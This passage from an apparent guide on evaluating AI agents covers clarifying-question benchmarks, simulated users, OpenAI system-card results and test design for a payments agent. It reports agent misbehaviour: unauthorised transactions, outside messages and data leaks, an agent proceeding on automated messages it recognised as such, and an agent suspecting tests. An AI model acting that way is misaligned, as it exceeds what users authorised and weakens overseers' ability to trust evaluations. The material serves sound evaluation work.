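If the goal is missing, somebody will notice because the work usually stays unfinished, but an agent that is missing the rules finishes as often as ever and breaks them. The zero in the last row is a harsh score because nobody had told the agents the rules. But even when the instructions mentioned the rules and left their scope unclear, which should have been reason enough to ask, agents kept to them in only 46.6% of runs.

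Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with that agent's average result on the fully specified task. Success on tasks with no goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. On tasks with no rules it would have risen only to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about rules. The estimate assumes that every answer would have been complete and that the agent would have used it well.

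The estimate also changed the ranking of the harnesses. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with about 10% in the others. NullClaw was 2.3 percentage points behind Codex when questions went unanswered and 6.4 points ahead in the estimate. Leaving questions unanswered in a test therefore lowers the scores of agents that ask them.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, went further and calculated what each missing fact was worth. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses. An operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. For each fact, a solver (a program that finds the best plan) looks for the plan that limits the damage most if the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true:

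value of a fact = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

The loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that can't be carried out. Learning a fact has no value if the same plan is best either way. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe, so it is worth asking about.

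Unlike the value of information, this measure ignores how likely the fact is. In the payment example, refusing limits the loss to $800, so under this measure learning whether the instruction is bad would be worth $800, however likely a bad instruction is. The value of information from an infallible check is $760 if 5% of instructions are bad and $4 if one in 10,000 is.

Tang and colleagues matched facts that change the plan with similar ones that don't. In one task, the best routes change if van 1 has to be back by 10:00 but not if van 2 has to be back by 10:40. The table shows how often agents learned each kind of fact before they submitted their first plan:

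| Model | Questions per task | Facts that changed the plan | Matched irrelevant facts | First plans that could not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models had all the facts at the start, only 5–28% of first plans were unworkable, so most failures came from not finding out those facts. The three models that asked regularly did only slightly better than if they had asked without regard to the plan. Each model attempted each task only once, so part of that lead could be chance. The lead disappeared on the 17 larger tasks for which the solver could prove which plan was best. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the irrelevant ones.

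The operator answered only questions about specific things and would not respond to general ones such as "any other constraints?" A real manager might answer those, so agents could learn more in an office than they did in this test.

Letting agents try again hides poor questioning. The three models that asked regularly had average losses of 0.60 to 0.82 on their first plans, but 0.42 to 0.45 after up to two revisions. An agent that pays a thief gets no second attempt, so a test of the payments agent should score its first decision.

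### Why simulated users mislead

Paying people to answer an agent's questions in every run is expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. Tang and colleagues checked how well this works by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people left out the fact needed to correct it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user left it out in 7% of replies.

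This difference favours agents that don't ask. If an agent never asks and has two plans rejected, and the replies are independent, it still lacks the fact about 18% of the time with people and 0.5% of the time with the simulated user. The sessions showed a milder version of this effect, with the simulation making the agent look worse at planning but better at recovering. With the simulated user, 48.5% of first plans and 6.1% of final plans were unworkable, compared with 32.9% and 7.6% with people.

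The researchers then built a calibrated simulated user. They used ordinary code to set how it reacts to a plan, at rates taken from the human sessions. A language model selects the facts to include, and a second call to the model writes a reply of typical human length. This version left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies. On 24 tasks, the same agent reached the best plan more often with the calibrated user (20 times compared with 17), but its average final loss was slightly higher.

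Even the calibrated simulated user is too well informed for testing payments. It has notes on every missing fact and gave wrong or invented answers only 1.1% of the time. The people in the study also had notes, and a check of each plan. A real manager may not know the answer or may believe the fraudster, so the test needs some simulated users who confirm a forged account.

### What OpenAI has measured

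OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that an early agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, and in 100% of those involving financial transactions. OpenAI considered the overall figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The card doesn't report how often the agent asked needlessly, so an agent that asked before every click would have scored at least as well.

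More recent figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. OpenAI put models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files meant to cause mistakes. It ran the tests with and without a written policy that told the model when to get the user's approval:

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
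|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths for the older model and a little over a third for the newer one, which made far fewer even without the policy. These figures measure harm directly, which is better than counting confirmations. But they too leave out how many questions the agent asked, so they can't show whether the policy was worth the interruptions. The rates are higher than in ordinary use because OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult.

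An outside test described in the same card shows why testers should also record whether an agent waits for the answer. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra often asked the user's permission for certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed it had recognised that the messages were automated.

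### A test for the payments agent

The company can begin by replaying old orders. It restores each case to the point before the payment, replaces the payment tool with one that records the transfer without sending money, and lets the agent continue. Someone who knows the case has to answer the agent's questions, since the logs contain no replies to new questions. The replay will show how many questions the agent asks, how many good payments it refuses, and how often an answer changes what it does.

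OpenAI used replays to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 of its own logged coding tasks. Each model wrote a new final turn for the same conversation, while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. At Astra's rate, a replay of 1,000 tasks would have a 53% chance of showing no serious misbehaviour.

Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the replays, compared with under 1% in the original records. Astra still had an advantage when replays in which either model showed suspicion were excluded, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

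Because real fraud is rare, the company has to plant bad instructions to measure how many get through. These should cover all four faults: an ambiguous order, a mistaken manager, outdated bank details and a forged email. The manager whose name appears on a forged email has to agree beforehand, as do any suppliers whose staff will take the calls. The company should tell reviewers that it will plant requests at some point, but not which ones. That warning may make them more careful than usual, so their catch rate is probably higher in the test than in normal work.

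The company should then change only the amount in an email. With the numbers used so far, the agent should pay a $300 bill, call about bills of $1,000 and $40,000, and refuse a $300,000 one. If it asks equally often at every amount, it isn't weighing the stakes. Reliably telling a 50% rate of asking from a 60% rate takes about 385 separate cases at each amount. The company can also borrow the matched facts from Ask2Decide. For example, for a supplier paid by bank transfer, a new account number should prompt a call, but a new postal address shouldn't.

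The number of planted cases depends on how rare a miss the company wants to rule out. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The company can rule out a rate of m with 95% confidence once this chance falls below 5%:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed if there are no misses | Cases needed if there is one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
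| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

All 299 test cases have to be bad instructions. If 5% of real emails contain one, the company would have to wait for about 6,000 emails to collect that many. For the $40,000 payment, each percentage point of misses costs $20 per email, so 299 planted cases without a miss would limit the loss to about $20 per email. Cutting that limit to $2 would take another 2,700 cases, which makes sense only for a company that handles many such payments.

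A test needs varied emails, because rerunning the same few can miss wordings that fool the agent. Suppose 10% of forgeries use a wording that fools it every time. A test with ten different forged emails has a 35% chance of including none of these, and rerunning the test doesn't change that. Some repetition is still useful because agents are inconsistent. In Huang and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of the unclear tasks, but all three times on only 11.0%.

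The company also needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the harness. Switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on unclear tasks by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.
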